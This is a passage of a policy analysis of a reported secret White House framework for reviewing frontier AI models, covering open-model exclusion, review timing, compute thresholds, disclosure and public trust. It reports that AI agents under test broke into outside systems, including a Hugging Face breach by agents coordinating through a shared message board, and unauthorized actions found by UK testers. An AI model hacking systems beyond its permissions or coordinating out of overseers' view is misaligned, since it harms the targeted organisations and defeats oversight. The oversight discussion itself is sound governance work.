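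The framework's vagueness matters less to the leading companies. Ramkumar's sources expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have to work with the administration, whereas SpaceX and Meta might not. A company in Meta's position would have to guess whether it had to, and the White House could disagree. Other parts of the government also found the framework too vague, so they pressed the White House for fuller arrangements with the leading developers, according to a WIRED report summarized in Chinese by 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026).

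### The exclusion of open models

The best-supported leak is that the framework excludes open models. *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (Reuters, 2026) cites two sources who confirmed this, and Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy. A White House official later told WIRED that the framework would expand to open models within months, which implies that it didn't yet cover them.

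Axios also reported a clause under which nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. Officials therefore couldn't cite the framework to make anyone take down or stop using an open model. But the clause, as Axios described it, would not stop an agency from acting under another law. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had considered using the Entity List, a trade blacklist, to stop Americans from accessing Chinese models without a licence.

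The reported clause does not protect open models before release, which is when a review would be most useful. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) points out that a powerful open model is hard to recall once people have downloaded it, and that they can remove its safeguards.

At the briefing, officials told companies they were considering adding open models to the framework, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). The Journal also reported that a breakthrough in an open model's abilities could bring it under review, as summarized in 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The official in WIRED's 13 August report was more definite, saying the framework would cover open models once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

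PYMNTS described this as a reversal, or at least a softening, of what officials had told companies earlier in the month. Mitchell's account suggests a smaller change, because the companies had heard about the possibility at the briefing. WIRED's sources said officials worried about a double standard if only closed models could get government approval, but also feared that up to 30 days of testing would slow open development.

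Nolan observed that the exclusion leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open ones from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But a voluntary American scheme was unlikely to reach those companies anyway. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's and Alibaba's models. Another source said it depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have little reason to care about.

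### Access during the review

Axios reported that during the 30-day review "employees would be limited from accessing models", but did not specify whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the provision would address a weakness in many proposals for AI oversight, which ignore what companies do with a model before they release it. But a company that had started using its new model for programming could lose much of that use for up to a month.

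The phrase could instead refer to government employees. Axios mentioned the limit alongside secure storage and access logs, and the June order required terms on insider risk. Politico also reported a concession that makes a strict ban on the developer's staff less likely. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to continue A/B testing during model development without government interference, and the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives users different versions of a product and compares the results. Its staff could hardly do that, or fix problems that government testers found, without access to the model. But the concession may apply only before the review begins, so it doesn't settle whose employees the phrase refers to.

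The security provisions are clearer. Models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who accessed them. This could help investigators trace a leak, but it is unclear whether developers could inspect the logs.

Axios wrote that the models would be "stored" in these environments, which suggests that the government would hold a copy of the weights and have to guard it. But a source may have used the word loosely. If government testers instead used the models on the developers' computers, the developers would remain responsible for guarding the weights.

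### Who reviews a model, and when

Axios reported that various administration officials would take part in the review, rather than a single office or agency. This fits the June order, which divided the work among several departments. The arrangement could combine the NSA's knowledge of hacking with CISA's knowledge of infrastructure. But a developer may not know who can settle a disagreement between agencies, and each additional reviewer is another person with access to a valuable model.

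Officials may also not have decided yet who would do what. Campus Technology reported that the White House was still finalizing the roles of NIST and CISA after the briefing. In September, sources told Axios that they still didn't know who would review the models or how a company should approach the government.

At the briefing, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, people familiar with the discussions told Axios. This may have been spoken advice and not part of the framework's text. Testers would learn more about what customers will get from a nearly finished model, because an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) may lack abilities or safeguards that the finished model will have.

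The drawback is that they would learn it late, when the developer has less time to make changes, and would miss problems during development. Nolan says OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in early May, while the company was evaluating an unreleased model. Those notes grew into the message board that agents used to coordinate before the Hugging Face breach in July.

### No process for public incident reports

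Sources told Axios in September that the final text has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. The June order had not called for one. But by early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

Other rules leave American companies considerable freedom over what to tell the public about a breach like the one at Hugging Face, and when. Axios noted that Congress has not passed a law defining an incident or specifying who should investigate one, and that state laws don't cover that breach. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but only to regulators.

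OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach itself, but Hugging Face published the analysis on 4 August that counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models between 9 and 13 July, Mitchell reported. Hugging Face is a technology company that could investigate the attack, whereas a small business might not have noticed it.

Axios' finding concerns only public reports, so the framework could still require companies to report incidents privately to the government. Private reports would help officials respond but might not warn other companies running similar tests. A White House official did not dispute the finding and told Axios only that the administration was still working with industry to implement the framework.

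### How reliable the leaks are

The table shows who supplied each detail and whether another outlet found its own source for it.

| Reported detail | Original sourcing | Confirmation by a second outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Only closed, state-of-the-art models covered | Axios: multiple sources briefed on the meetings | Yes, by Ramkumar, with a different definition |
| Key terms not clearly defined | Axios: the same group | Yes, by Nolan's source; Ramkumar's sources also called the definition open to interpretation |
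| Open models excluded | Axios: the same group | Yes, by Reuters, Ramkumar, Dahlkamp and colleagues and Mitchell |
| Clause protecting released open models | Axios: the same group | None found |
| Limits on employees' access | Axios: apparently the same group | None found; Nolan credits Axios |
| Secure storage and access logs | Axios: apparently the same group | None found; Nolan repeats it without a new source |
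| Several officials as reviewers | Axios: apparently the same group | None found; Nolan repeats it without a new source |
| Preference for models close to release | Axios: people familiar with the discussions | None found; Nolan attributes it to reports |
| A/B testing concession | Politico, relayed by Campus Technology | None found |
| No public incident reporting | Axios: unnamed sources, number not given | None found |

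As with the reports of the decision not to publish, the outlets may have shared sources, so even the confirmed details may not have been confirmed fully independently. Someone "briefed on meetings" may also have only heard about the text from a colleague who saw it.

Those who did see the framework could not scan or photograph it. After one supervised reading, a person can probably remember whether it covers open models. Exact wording is much harder to remember, and it can change what a provision does. For example, changing "may" to "shall" turns permission for officials to keep a log into a requirement. Accounts gave two versions of even a central definition, what counts as covered. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also have confused the framework with an earlier draft they had read.

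The leaks are therefore good evidence that the framework excluded open models in August, but weak evidence of exactly what the protective clause or the limit on employees requires. The evidence for the incident-reporting finding is stronger than weak but less than good, because a reader would probably notice that a whole process was missing but could overlook a brief mention of it.

The leaks are also incomplete. The June order required terms on intellectual property and nondisclosure, but the published accounts don't describe them. The framework may still include them, since the sources may have forgotten them, thought them routine or preferred not to discuss them.

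### What stayed unknown

More than two months after the briefing, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed three basic questions as unresolved: which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The leaks had partly answered the first question, but they did not show whether the framework covers models from a company just behind the leaders.

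It is also unclear whether the 30-day review starts when the developer hands over a model, when the government agrees that the model is covered, or when testers have it working. If OpenAI's month of previewing GPT-5.6 to the government had counted, a 30-day review would have been over by the time the first partners got the model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, used this case to argue that officials had not defined the start of the review, the grounds for extending it or what happens when time runs out.

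None of the leaks shows what happens at the deadline. The framework might let the developer go ahead, allow the government to ask for more time, or leave the two to negotiate. Participation is voluntary, but a company that remembered the Fable 5 shutdown would probably want an explicit answer before releasing a model without the evaluation results.

Outsiders also don't know whether foreign governments can be trusted partners, or how officials choose American ones. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, warns that the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. Conner presents this as a hypothetical. Such favouritism might be harder because developers help choose partners, but outsiders would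 struggle to detect it.

Restrictions on foreign testers could have a more immediate effect. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July and found 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, Nolan reported. The framework's nondisclosure terms might only stop American officials from revealing a developer's secrets, or they might also stop the developer from giving a model to British testers during the American review. In June, the US government's directive to Anthropic barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5, with no reported exception for allied governments' testers.

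## Michelle De Mooy's five questions, tested against the record

The day after the White House briefing, Michelle De Mooy, a consultant and researcher on AI governance, proposed standards for judging the framework, which she hadn't seen. Other writers had already criticized the secrecy, so her article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press described what a fair review would involve. She posed five questions, and her test was whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer them.

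De Mooy starts by conceding that security review before release is reasonable in principle, because a model that is good at hacking is a "dual-use" technology, with both civilian and military applications, and governments have reviewed such technologies for decades. In July the Congressional Research Service had made a similar comparison, to the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control agreement. De Mooy also accepts that some details of the government's tests should stay classified, but she objects to review without rules.

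De Mooy distinguishes a governance process from a "reservation of discretion". In a governance process, officials publish their thresholds, keep to time limits, reach outcomes that others can understand, and are accountable for those outcomes. Under discretion, outcomes depend on relationships and "too often, on politics". Suppose two developers submit equally capable models, and one gets through in a week while the other waits a month. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials found a problem in the second model or just disliked its developer.

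Discretion lets officials respond to dangers that no rule anticipated. De Mooy leaves room for this. She would let the government update its criteria and restrict a model under a named legal power, as long as it explains itself.

Her distinction differs slightly from the one between public and secret rules. The framework may contain firm time limits that the six large companies at the briefing have read and can rely on, but their customers and Congress could not check whether officials kept to those limits.

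### What makes a model covered

De Mooy wants officials to state, in unclassified form, which kinds of capability make a model covered, what standard of evidence applies, and how the NSA director reaches a decision. A developer should be able to predict, before training finishes, whether its model will face review.

The June order, as printed in the Federal Register, partly meets this standard because it limits the test to hacking and names the officials the NSA director must consult. But it contains no standard of evidence, so a developer doesn't know whether one successful break-in out of a hundred attempts would be enough, or whether testers would first switch off the model's safeguards. The leaked definition doesn't settle either question.

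Predicting the answer before training ends would be hard even with published criteria, because nobody can be sure from a hacking test on an unfinished model how the finished one will perform. Developers can make rough forecasts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, can use "pretraining loss" to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of its training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. But later training can add abilities that the loss does not reflect.

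Lawmakers have used computing power because it is easier to know in advance. De Mooy cites a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations during training) in an earlier federal policy, a draft federal bill and California's SB 1047, and one of 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed a narrower bill, SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 also uses 10²⁶, so De Mooy's point holds even though she cited the wrong California bill.

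### Export controls as a precedent

De Mooy's main precedent for combining public thresholds with secret tests is export control. She argues that the government has for decades published the technical specifications at which controls apply while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by keeping the tests secret but publishing a screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review.

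The encryption export rules are a good match. Entry 5A002 of the Commerce Control List, the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods, covers many products that encrypt data with a symmetric key (one that the sender and recipient share) longer than 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker might need. An engineer knows the key length before building the product, and publishing the threshold doesn't reveal which codes the NSA can break.

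Officials could describe an AI threshold in much the same way. They might announce that a model is covered if it can break into a simulated company network without human help, while keeping the test's networks and software flaws secret. This would address most of the reasons Hickok accepts for keeping a benchmark secret.

The analogy is weaker for measurement. Engineers choose a key's length, which determines how many guesses an attacker needs, but they often discover how well a model can hack only by testing it. They do choose how much computing power to train a model with, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in hacking ability.

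Encryption and AI thresholds also go out of date in opposite directions. Ordinary products now use keys of 128 bits or more, so a 56-bit threshold covers far more products than it once did, and Commerce compensates with exemptions. A fixed threshold for computing power covers fewer of the important models as training methods improve.

Export controls also show how companies respond to a published number. In October 2022 Commerce restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data. Because the thresholds were public, companies could see exactly what the rules covered and how to avoid them. Nvidia then sold a version of its A100 chip in China, the A800, with the data speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Commerce closed the gap a year later by dropping the data-speed condition.

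The biggest difference is that export controls rest on a statute and carry penalties, whereas the framework is voluntary. If officials published a threshold under the June order, developers would know when officials hoped to hear from them, but the law would not require them to make contact.

Export law has published thresholds, but it also gives officials plenty of discretion. The June directive that took Anthropic's models offline applied only to that company, which could not have predicted it from any published specification. De Mooy's precedent strongly suggests that the government can publish thresholds without exposing secret methods, but it does little to show that publishing them would stop officials from acting outside them.

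### A threshold of 10²⁶, in numbers

If the government adopted a public screen at 10²⁶ training operations, it would miss a model that is excellent at hacking but was trained with 8 × 10²⁵, 20% below the threshold. The developer may have used less compute because it found a more efficient way to train, not because it was trying to avoid review.

De Mooy argues that training after pretraining can change what a model can do without pushing it over a compute threshold. Developers use this later training to improve a model. It includes fine-tuning (more training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. California's law partly deals with this by including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes in its compute count, according to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial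 Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick. But a small amount of later training still wouldn't take the model in the example over the threshold.

| Public screen | Model's training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶, all training counted | 8 × 10²⁵ in pretraining only | Missed, at 80% of the threshold |
| 10²⁶, all training counted | The same, plus 1 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning | Missed, at 90% of the threshold |
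| 10²⁶, all training counted | The same pretraining, plus 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning | Caught, at 110% of the threshold |
| 10²⁶, pretraining only | The same pretraining, plus 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning | Missed, at 80% of the threshold |
| 10²⁵, all training counted | 8 × 10²⁵ in pretraining only | Caught, at eight times the threshold |

Figures for real models suggest that later training can matter a great deal. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In the same article, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137, while o3, which OpenAI trained to reason, scored 149. The test setups differed, so small gaps may mean little. The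 scores also don't show how many operations the later training used, so they are stronger evidence against measuring pretraining alone than against counting all training.

The example is realistic. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figures include later training. California's counting method would therefore miss these models too.

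"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread, pointed out that Mythos and Fable may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the screen would have caught the models that caused the most alarm in Washington. But it might not catch their successors or imitators. Nesov guessed that methods developed in 2026 could make training about three times as efficient. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is also a guess, a developer could now match it with about 10²⁶.

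Even a much slower rate of improvement would soon outdate the threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency at about 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using 8 × 10²⁵ after five months, and using 10²⁵ after about four and a half years.

McCandlish proposes lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently. This makes the proposal look less self-serving, although it would exempt small developers and still cover Anthropic's main rivals. He also blamed the 10²⁶ threshold for leaving the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. Pho reports only that California considered the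 breach below SB 53's "reporting threshold", which could instead refer to how much harm an incident causes.

With a lower threshold, the government would have to examine more harmless models and would still miss some worrying ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below 10²⁶, even though CAISI had found them much easier to hijack and jailbreak than American models.

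De Mooy anticipated much of this. She calls computing power "a screen, not a definition of risk" and would pair any trigger with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for important changes after training, and attention to how widely a developer releases a model and whether it publishes the weights. But she doesn't spell out how she would combine the screen and the tests. If only models above the threshold go on to capability tests, the model at 8 × 10²⁵ never gets tested. If either the threshold or a test result can trigger review, the tests could catch that model, but someone would have to test models below the threshold, and a developer could no longer avoid review just by staying below it.

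The best arrangement may be a low public threshold at which developers must come forward, followed by capability tests that quickly clear most of them. The June order skips the threshold and relies on a capability test. Such a test is better at finding dangerous models than counting operations, and the government could keep it while publishing a plain description of the capabilities it is testing for.

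### When the review period runs out

De Mooy's second question is how long a review can last and what happens when time runs out. She wants a fixed maximum and a "default to release", meaning the developer can release the model if officials have not decided by the deadline. To hold a model longer, the government would have to name a legal power and explain why it applies. Each review would end in one of five ways: approval, approval with conditions, limited release, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. Officials would have to justify the outcome in writing, using published standards.

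The order's 30-day maximum meets the first part of this. The order also arguably implies a default to release, since it does not authorize preclearance and refers to the date on which developers "plan to release" a model. But no published rule requires officials to let a release proceed after 30 days.

In June, Commerce restricted Anthropic's models under a named statute and gave a broad reason without details. Officials limited GPT-5.6 the same month by request, without naming any law. The Anthropic shutdown was much harsher, but it came closer to De Mooy's standard on this one point.

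De Mooy also doesn't specify whether her default to release means release to trusted partners or to the public. If it let a developer release straight to the public on day 31, hospitals and utilities would lose the head start the order was meant to give them. If it allowed release only to trusted partners, the public could still wait indefinitely.

The main argument against such a default is that the agency may not have enough staff to finish its reviews on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this argument about a different proposal, which would make CAISI evaluations mandatory but let developers release a model if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement would work only if CAISI could keep up. If five developers each submitted four models a year and every review took 30 days, the reviews would take 600 days of work. CAISI would need at least two teams working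 all year, and more if several companies released models in the same month. A developer could also make CAISI miss its deadline by giving testers slow or incomplete access.

De Mooy's five outcomes partly address this, because an unfinished review could end in a delay of fixed length. She would need to limit how often officials could extend the delay, or repeated short extensions could make it indefinite.

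Export law again offers a precedent, here for a 30-day default in a field that matters to the NSA. Under section 740.17 of the Export Administration Regulations, a company selling certain encryption products abroad submits a technical description to the Commerce Department and can generally start exporting 30 days later, without waiting for approval. The default works partly because Commerce can pause the 30-day period if it needs more information. A rule for AI models would need a similar provision for cases where reviewers lack access.

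### Who gets early access

De Mooy considers the list of organisations with early access the least examined part of the process and potentially the most consequential. By her count, about 100 organisations had access, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them. She calls this industrial policy without accountability, because a company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can gain a commercial advantage as well as better security. She argues that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on the list.

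The June order states a purpose for early access but no criteria, and companies' statements have added little. When Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to return in late June, Anthropic described the recipients as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). That description could fit thousands of organisations.

There is a reasonable case for not publishing the names, because an organisation with early access to a model like Mythos 5 becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal its login details. But that risk doesn't justify hiding the criteria. Officials could announce, for example, that a hospital needs a security team of a certain size and controls on who can log in. Hospitals could then prepare to apply, and those turned down would know what to improve. Officials could still apply the criteria unevenly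 to favour some organisations, but an inspector general with access to the names could check for that without publishing the list.

### Contesting a decision

A developer can't challenge a decision it doesn't understand, so De Mooy wants officials to explain their evidence, their reasoning and the standard they applied, withholding only what they must for national security. She also wants the developer to be told how to get a restriction lifted and to be able to appeal to a different government authority. She says companies have at least these rights under other kinds of regulation, including drugs, aviation and export controls.

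The June order provides none of them. Section 5 creates no enforceable right, and none of the leaks mentions an appeal. A developer that disagrees with a voluntary review can release its model anyway, but a finding that the model is dangerous could lead another agency to restrict it, as Commerce did with Anthropic. The developer would then most need a right to contest the finding, but it would have to challenge the restriction under export law.

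Her comparison with export controls holds up well for ordinary licence applications, where the rules are close to what she wants for AI developers. Under section 750.6 of the Export Administration Regulations, when Commerce intends to refuse a licence, it must give the applicant its reasons, the legal basis and any changes that might lead it to reconsider, all in writing. It must also give the specific considerations behind the decision, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant then has 20 days to respond.

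Copying export controls would give developers better explanations, but not the independent appeal that De Mooy wants. Companies appeal to the Commerce undersecretary who runs the export control bureau, not to a separate authority. In 2026 that was Jeffrey Kessler, who publicly defended the action against Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the court review that companies can seek against other agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. The letter to Anthropic imposed a new licence requirement with immediate effect, so the company had no refused application to respond to.

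### What the public is told

De Mooy's last question is what the public will learn, and when. At a minimum, she wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided; unclassified summaries for Congress; and prompt notice, with reasons, whenever a review leads to a restriction. She thinks classification should protect technical findings, but not the existence or outcome of a review.

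None of this is in the June order. Hickok had already objected that the order required no unclassified reports to Congress and gave no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The administration also told CAISI to pause its public reports. The public knows how long Fable 5 was offline and how long GPT-5.6 stayed limited mainly because the two companies announced the dates. It has no comparable way to learn about a model that a developer quietly delayed or changed after a private conversation with officials.

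Annual figures would take little work to produce and would reveal little to an adversary. With so few frontier developers, readers could sometimes guess which company a restriction concerned, but De Mooy's notice requirement would make the company's name public anyway. Immediate notice is harder to justify when nobody outside the company knows the model exists, because it could reveal a commercial secret. Officials might reasonably delay naming the developer in that case.

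She also suggests that companies could advertise that a model had completed the 30-day review, which would give them a reason to take part. This idea is riskier because, if the standard is secret, customers can't tell whether the model passed a demanding test or only waited out the 30 days. A hospital might also mistake the label for evidence that the model gives safe medical advice, even though the order covers only hacking.

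De Mooy thinks a duty to report is only a suggestion unless officials face consequences for ignoring it. If the reviewing authority failed to report, it would have to notify Congress or an inspector general. Repeated failures would end the scheme or return it to Congress for renewal. That penalty would work better under a statute than under the June order, because if the voluntary framework expired, Commerce would keep its export powers and developers would lose whatever protections the framework gave them.

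### Systems of interacting agents

De Mooy's final criticism applies to public thresholds as much as secret ones. Both apply to one model at a time, but she argues that important capabilities increasingly come from systems of models that share memory, use tools and pass work to one another. Such systems can also produce training data for later models. To judge how dangerous a system is, a reviewer would need to know which tools and data each agent can reach, whether one agent can pass its permissions to another, and how a mistake might spread.

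The Hugging Face breach supports her. The agents that carried it out coordinated through a shared message board, and testing a single agent would not have revealed that coordination. Counting training operations wouldn't reveal it either, because the count is the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or ten thousand copies working together.

Nothing in the June order prevents government testers from running groups of agents during a 30-day review, but they could not test every arrangement that customers might later build. A bank could connect a reviewed model to its payment systems, add agents from two other developers, and create a risk that none of the three models posed alone. De Mooy would therefore hold accountable both the companies that train the models and whoever combines and deploys them. She accepts that frontier model review does not have to solve this problem, but wants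 officials to at least acknowledge it.

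## Whether a secret review can earn public trust

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued on 10 August that the purpose of evaluating AI models is to build trust. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) wrote that secrecy defeats that purpose, because nobody outside can check the review.

### A second opinion

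Developers have an incentive to call their models safe. Londoño describes evaluation as a second voice that tells the public whether a developer's claims are sound or the developer missed a critical flaw. He also sees a credible review as useful to businesses. If a bank installs a model and something goes wrong, the review would help it tell whether it set the model up badly or the model was already faulty.

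A government review reassures people only if they have some reason to trust the evaluators. Outsiders don't know who the evaluators are, what they assume or whether they are competent, so the public has to take the White House's word as well as the company's.

After the Hugging Face breach, readers could check OpenAI's account against an outside one. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the two groups used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the coordination among roughly 1,200 AI agents, some 700 of which joined the attack. The complaint adds that these evaluators can't tell whether the government's framework tests for the same kind of failure.

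However, OpenAI chose to let them in. A commentary on the July incidents in Fortune (2026) objects that the public knows only what the companies decided to disclose, and that no independent institution could have required them to disclose anything. That is a good argument for government review, but if the findings stay secret, the public would be just as dependent on what the companies choose to disclose.

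The reviewers' capacity is open to doubt because the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget, according to the Brennan Center. OpenAI's Sam Altman did call the government's technical abilities impressive after the GPT-5.6 review, but he had just spent weeks seeking officials' support for a release. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, points out that the public can't judge "the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

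Londoño overstates his case in two ways. He writes that, according to Axios, the framework "will not mention" the evaluation criteria or the trusted partners. Axios reported only that the public wouldn't see the document and that it was unclear who the partners were. He also treats reassurance as the main purpose of the review, but the June order is mostly about security. If government testers find a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, people are safer even if they never hear about it. A secret review can therefore do some good, but it can't give customers or the public a reason to believe that it has.

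Homeland Security Newswire, which often republishes other organisations' articles, reportedly carried the same criticism. Cato's licence allows noncommercial republication with credit, so the piece may be a reprint of Londoño's post and shouldn't count as a second, independent criticism.

### Suspicions of cronyism

Londoño argues that secrecy makes approvals and refusals equally suspect. If officials approve a model, people may wonder whether its developer has friends in the White House or whether the evaluators ignored a serious flaw. If officials call a model unsafe, as they did with Fable 5, people may wonder whether the decision is meant to punish its developer.

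The suspicion has some basis. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of making companies compete for favourable treatment and of retaliating against those that restricted how their AI technology could be used. The best-known case of alleged retaliation is the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of Claude. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

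Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad*, a polemic, suggests that secrecy hides whom the administration let write the rules. It quotes a news report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions. The executives privately built a case for open models, and the framework that officials showed on 4 August excluded open models. This sequence suggests that the lobbying may have worked but doesn't prove it, since there were independent reasons to exclude open models.

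None of this shows that officials favoured anyone in a review under the framework. But the secrecy also hurts honest officials, because they can't point to a published rule and show that they followed it. Even with published criteria, outsiders would need to see some outcomes to check that officials applied the criteria evenly.

The complaint about favouritism came from the right as well as the left. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, credits the administration with good intentions but calls the secrecy "trust-destroying". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. These reactions show that policy specialists distrust the process, but Londoño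 offers no survey or other evidence of how the wider public sees it.

### Accountability

ARI, the group behind the July letter about the Hugging Face breach, objected to the secrecy as soon as the news broke. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, as saying that a rulebook can restrain companies only "if people outside those companies know what the rules are". Carson compares AI to banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation and customers need to know that their bank meets strong standards.

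Banking is a good comparison, though it supports only part of what Carson wants. Regulators publish the rules on how much capital a bank must hold, and the Federal Reserve publishes each large bank's stress test results. But examiners' overall ratings of individual banks are confidential, and a bank may not disclose its own. Regulators worry that publishing a bad rating could start a run, and that banks would be less frank with examiners if ratings were public. The example supports publishing the AI framework's rules but allows for keeping some findings about individual companies private.

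Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't properly oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Congressional committees already oversee secret intelligence programs in closed sessions, so officials could answer the first objection without publishing anything. But closed sessions wouldn't help courts, researchers or customers.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Civilian control might help but wouldn't guarantee openness, since the administration told CAISI, a civilian body, to stop publishing.

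Another option is to let a few outsiders check the secret work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody else can catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

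This would help most with technical mistakes. Someone outside the NSA could notice, for example, that testers had given a model too little time to complete a realistic attack. It would do less about cronyism, because these centres would be independent of the companies but not fully independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them.

### When a reviewed model causes harm

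Londoño also asks whether a developer could be held liable if it made a false safety claim, passed the government's review and then released a model that caused damage. *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), a Cato Institute news release, repeated the question the next day.

A company whose AI model has gone through the federal review could probably still be sued under state law. Federal approval can protect a company from such lawsuits, but usually because Congress has provided for it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked a patient's claims about a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration had approved, because a federal statute overrides state requirements for such devices that differ from the federal ones. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug even though the agency had approved its warning label. The drug law had no equivalent clause.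 The June order is not a statute, participation is voluntary, and nothing in the order grants immunity.

Secrecy could still affect the outcome of a lawsuit. If criminals used a reviewed model to hack a hospital, the hospital might sue the developer for negligence. The developer might argue that it acted responsibly by giving the model to the government for 30 days. The hospital would want to know what the testers tried, what they found and whether the developer ignored a warning. If the results are classified or covered by a nondisclosure agreement, the hospital may never learn that officials had found the weakness the criminals used. Secrecy could also hurt a careful developer, which might not be allowed to show the court that its model had passed.

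### The case for secrecy

Officials have said little to defend the decision beyond the unnamed official's remark to Axios on 3 August. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office ran the briefing, spoke at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas the next day. He defended a "flexible, adaptable structure" for sharing information between government and industry, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), and said formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. His objection applies to binding rules, which take a long time to change, but not to publishing voluntary guidance.

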